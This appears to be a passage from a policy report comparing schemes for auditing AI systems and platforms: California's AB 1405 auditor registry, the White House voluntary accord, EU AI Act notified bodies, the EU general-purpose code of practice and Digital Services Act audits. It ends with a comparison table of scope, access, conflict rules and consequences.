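Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls or processes that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so it could concern discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. A researcher who only tests what a model can do probably wouldn't need to register.

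To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications it has, a list of the laws it audits under and a description of its procedures, which the state publishes. This isn't accreditation, because the state doesn't have to check the auditor's competence first. The state's main power comes after registration, when it can investigate a complaint, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

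The conflict rules are more precise than those in Illinois:

- An auditor can't take the job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
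- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An auditor could still start discussing a job with the client the day after finishing the audit. Earlier drafts required a 12-month wait, but the legislature removed it. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

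The legislature also dropped an explicit duty of confidentiality. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a database entry on a version from March 2026, mentions a ban on unauthorised disclosure, but the final law has none. Clients will have to rely mainly on contracts and ordinary trade-secret law. Under the law, an auditor can't stop its employees from telling the authorities that the auditor is breaking the rules. Employees have no similar right to report that a client's system is dangerous, though such reports could matter more to the public.

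The audit report must state its scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a company could keep a bad report private unless another law required disclosure.

Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 provides for a study of independent verification instead of setting up a scheme.

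### A federal draft and a voluntary accord

*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, included provisions on IVOs. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before trying to pass a bill, so the provisions are not binding. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* at the end of September that Congress was still at an impasse over AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

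Illinois will let companies comply with its rules by meeting equivalent federal requirements, but only if those include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal audit law could make this option available immediately. Until such federal requirements exist, companies will have to follow the state's rules directly.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

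Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump on how it would work: "They're going to be policing each other." Competitors have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they have little access to one another's models and share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would lead to regulation.

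The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

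Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to criticise the drafts, but it would then be assessing standards it had helped write.

The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might let a specialist team test its models and question its staff for months, while the other hires a business partner to read a few policies. Anthropic might count its existing arrangement with Accenture as an assessment, since the accord doesn't appear to rule this out. Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, published methods and independent quality checks, with requirements that smaller developers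 can also afford.

The accord could still be useful as a trial. If the companies published their auditors' contracts and findings, legislators would have six examples to learn from before Illinois's first mandatory audits. The deadlines announced in December don't require the companies to publish the contracts or the findings.

### The EU AI Act: who may assess themselves?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates two main kinds of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending, education, policing and biometric identification. Providers of both must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and meet requirements on data and accuracy. They must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination,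 but the Act sets no maximum for how much a system's results may differ between groups.

For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the usual procedure for that product. For example, a notified body that assesses a diagnostic device also checks whether the device's AI meets the Act's requirements.

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. These include software that identifies people at a distance, infers sensitive characteristics from their bodies or recognises their emotions, where the Act permits such uses. Providers can assess these systems themselves if they fully apply official European technical standards. If the standards don't exist, or the provider follows them only in part, a notified body must do the assessment. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does it instead.

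The makers of the other systems on the list assess their own products. The maker of a CV-screening program, for example, checks its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration that the program complies, adds the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. A lender's scoring software goes through the same procedure, and a program like COMPAS probably would too. A customer who sees the mark may wrongly assume that an outsider has tested the product for bias.

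The argument for self-assessment is that Europe has few qualified assessors and thousands of products, so compulsory outside review would create long queues. Authorities can also inspect a product after it goes on sale and demand its records and, under strict conditions, its source code. They can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority has to suspect a problem before it knows which product to inspect, and a rejected job applicant rarely has the evidence to complain. Hiring and credit software would be good candidates for outside review if more assessors became available.

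Where a notified body is needed, it gets much better access than Illinois promises. It examines the technical file and has access to the training and test data, remotely if appropriate. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only after other methods have proved insufficient. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential.

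The provider chooses and pays the notified body. The body can't design or sell the systems it assesses, consult for their providers or have an economic interest in them. A provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another body, and notified bodies tell one another about refusals, so a company that fails can't quietly try a more lenient one. A refusal keeps the product off the market. Certificates for listed uses last up to four years and those for regulated products up to five, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

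The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the official standards weren't ready. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The delay gives notified bodies time to hire staff but leaves people exposed to unassessed systems for longer.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

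General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The AI Act requires the providers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detailed guidance, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

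Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The shortage exception is realistic because there are few frontier evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. As a safeguard, the code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The European Commission's AI Office would need to examine the terms offered as well as the length of the search.

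The code concentrates on four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also have to consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they don't have to commission a fairness audit. They send the AI Office a report on each model, along with any reports from outside evaluators, and publish a summary only if it is needed to reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn less from an evaluation under the code than from METR's voluntary reviews.

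Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Because these experts wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract, this power could be more valuable than the code's provision for outside evaluators.

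### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, protecting children and explaining how its algorithms recommend posts. The platform must also assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including discrimination, so the audit covers some aspects of fairness.

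The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer the auditor's questions. The platform chooses the auditor, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for the following 12. The auditor also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

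The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform has a month to write a plan for adopting them or explain why it won't. The platform publishes the audit report and the plan, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving the report.

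The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms, and many of the overall opinions were negative. The FDA's outside reviewers, by contrast, recommended clearance every time. But a negative opinion could mean anything from a few missing entries in a platform's public archive of advertisements to a serious failure to protect children. To tell which, readers have to look at the individual findings, which can run to hundreds of pages.

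The audits were better at checking specific duties than at judging whether a platform had reduced its risks enough. An auditor can check fairly easily whether an advertising archive is complete, but there is no agreed test for whether a recommendation algorithm does too much harm to teenagers. Auditors relied partly on benchmarks the platforms had chosen, much as an Illinois auditor will rely on the company's own framework. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on some of the most important questions.

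A negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission can use it as evidence, but must establish the breach itself before fining a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in 2023, before any of the audits were published, so the fine is better evidence for the value of a determined regulator than for that of the audits.

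### How the schemes compare

In almost every scheme, the company chooses and pays its own examiner. None uses the random assignment, pooled fees and routine repeat audits that worked in Gujarat. Illinois's audits and the White House accord concentrate on dangerous models and don't require fairness checks. The EU's code also focuses on large-scale harms. California's auditor rules, the EU's notified bodies and the DSA can all cover fairness, but they don't limit how much results may differ between groups. New York City's hiring law requires a fairness audit but sets no pass mark.

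| Scheme | Scope | Access | Who chooses and pays | Conflict rules | Publication | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Catastrophic risk only; large frontier developers | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The company | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on result | Summary and redacted report | Possible penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the underlying violation |
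| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Any AI risk, including fairness; voluntary | Left to the contract | The company | Criteria must address conflicts and control; fee can't depend on result | IVO reports on its methods, not its clients' results | None automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Audits of compliance with state law, including fairness | Left to the contract; report must disclose gaps | The company | No impairing ties, auditing one's own work or job talks during the audit | Auditor's details, not the audit report | None under this law; other state laws may apply |
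| White House accord (auditors due by 31 December 2026) | Safety controls at six companies; no fairness requirement | Undefined | The company | Undefined | No requirement announced | No enforcement mechanism |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Some biometric systems and regulated products; safety and fairness | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | The company, except for some police and immigration systems | No consulting for providers or economic interest in the systems | Mostly confidential | No certificate, so no sale |
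| EU code of practice (in use) | Mainly catastrophic and other large-scale risks | Enough for a proper evaluation | The company | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | Report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Company must reassess the risk; Commission can intervene |
| Digital Services Act (in force) | Large platforms' legal duties, including discrimination risks | All relevant data and premises | The company | Limits on related services; ten-year maximum; fee can't depend on result | Redacted report and response | Platform must respond; Commission may investigate and fine |
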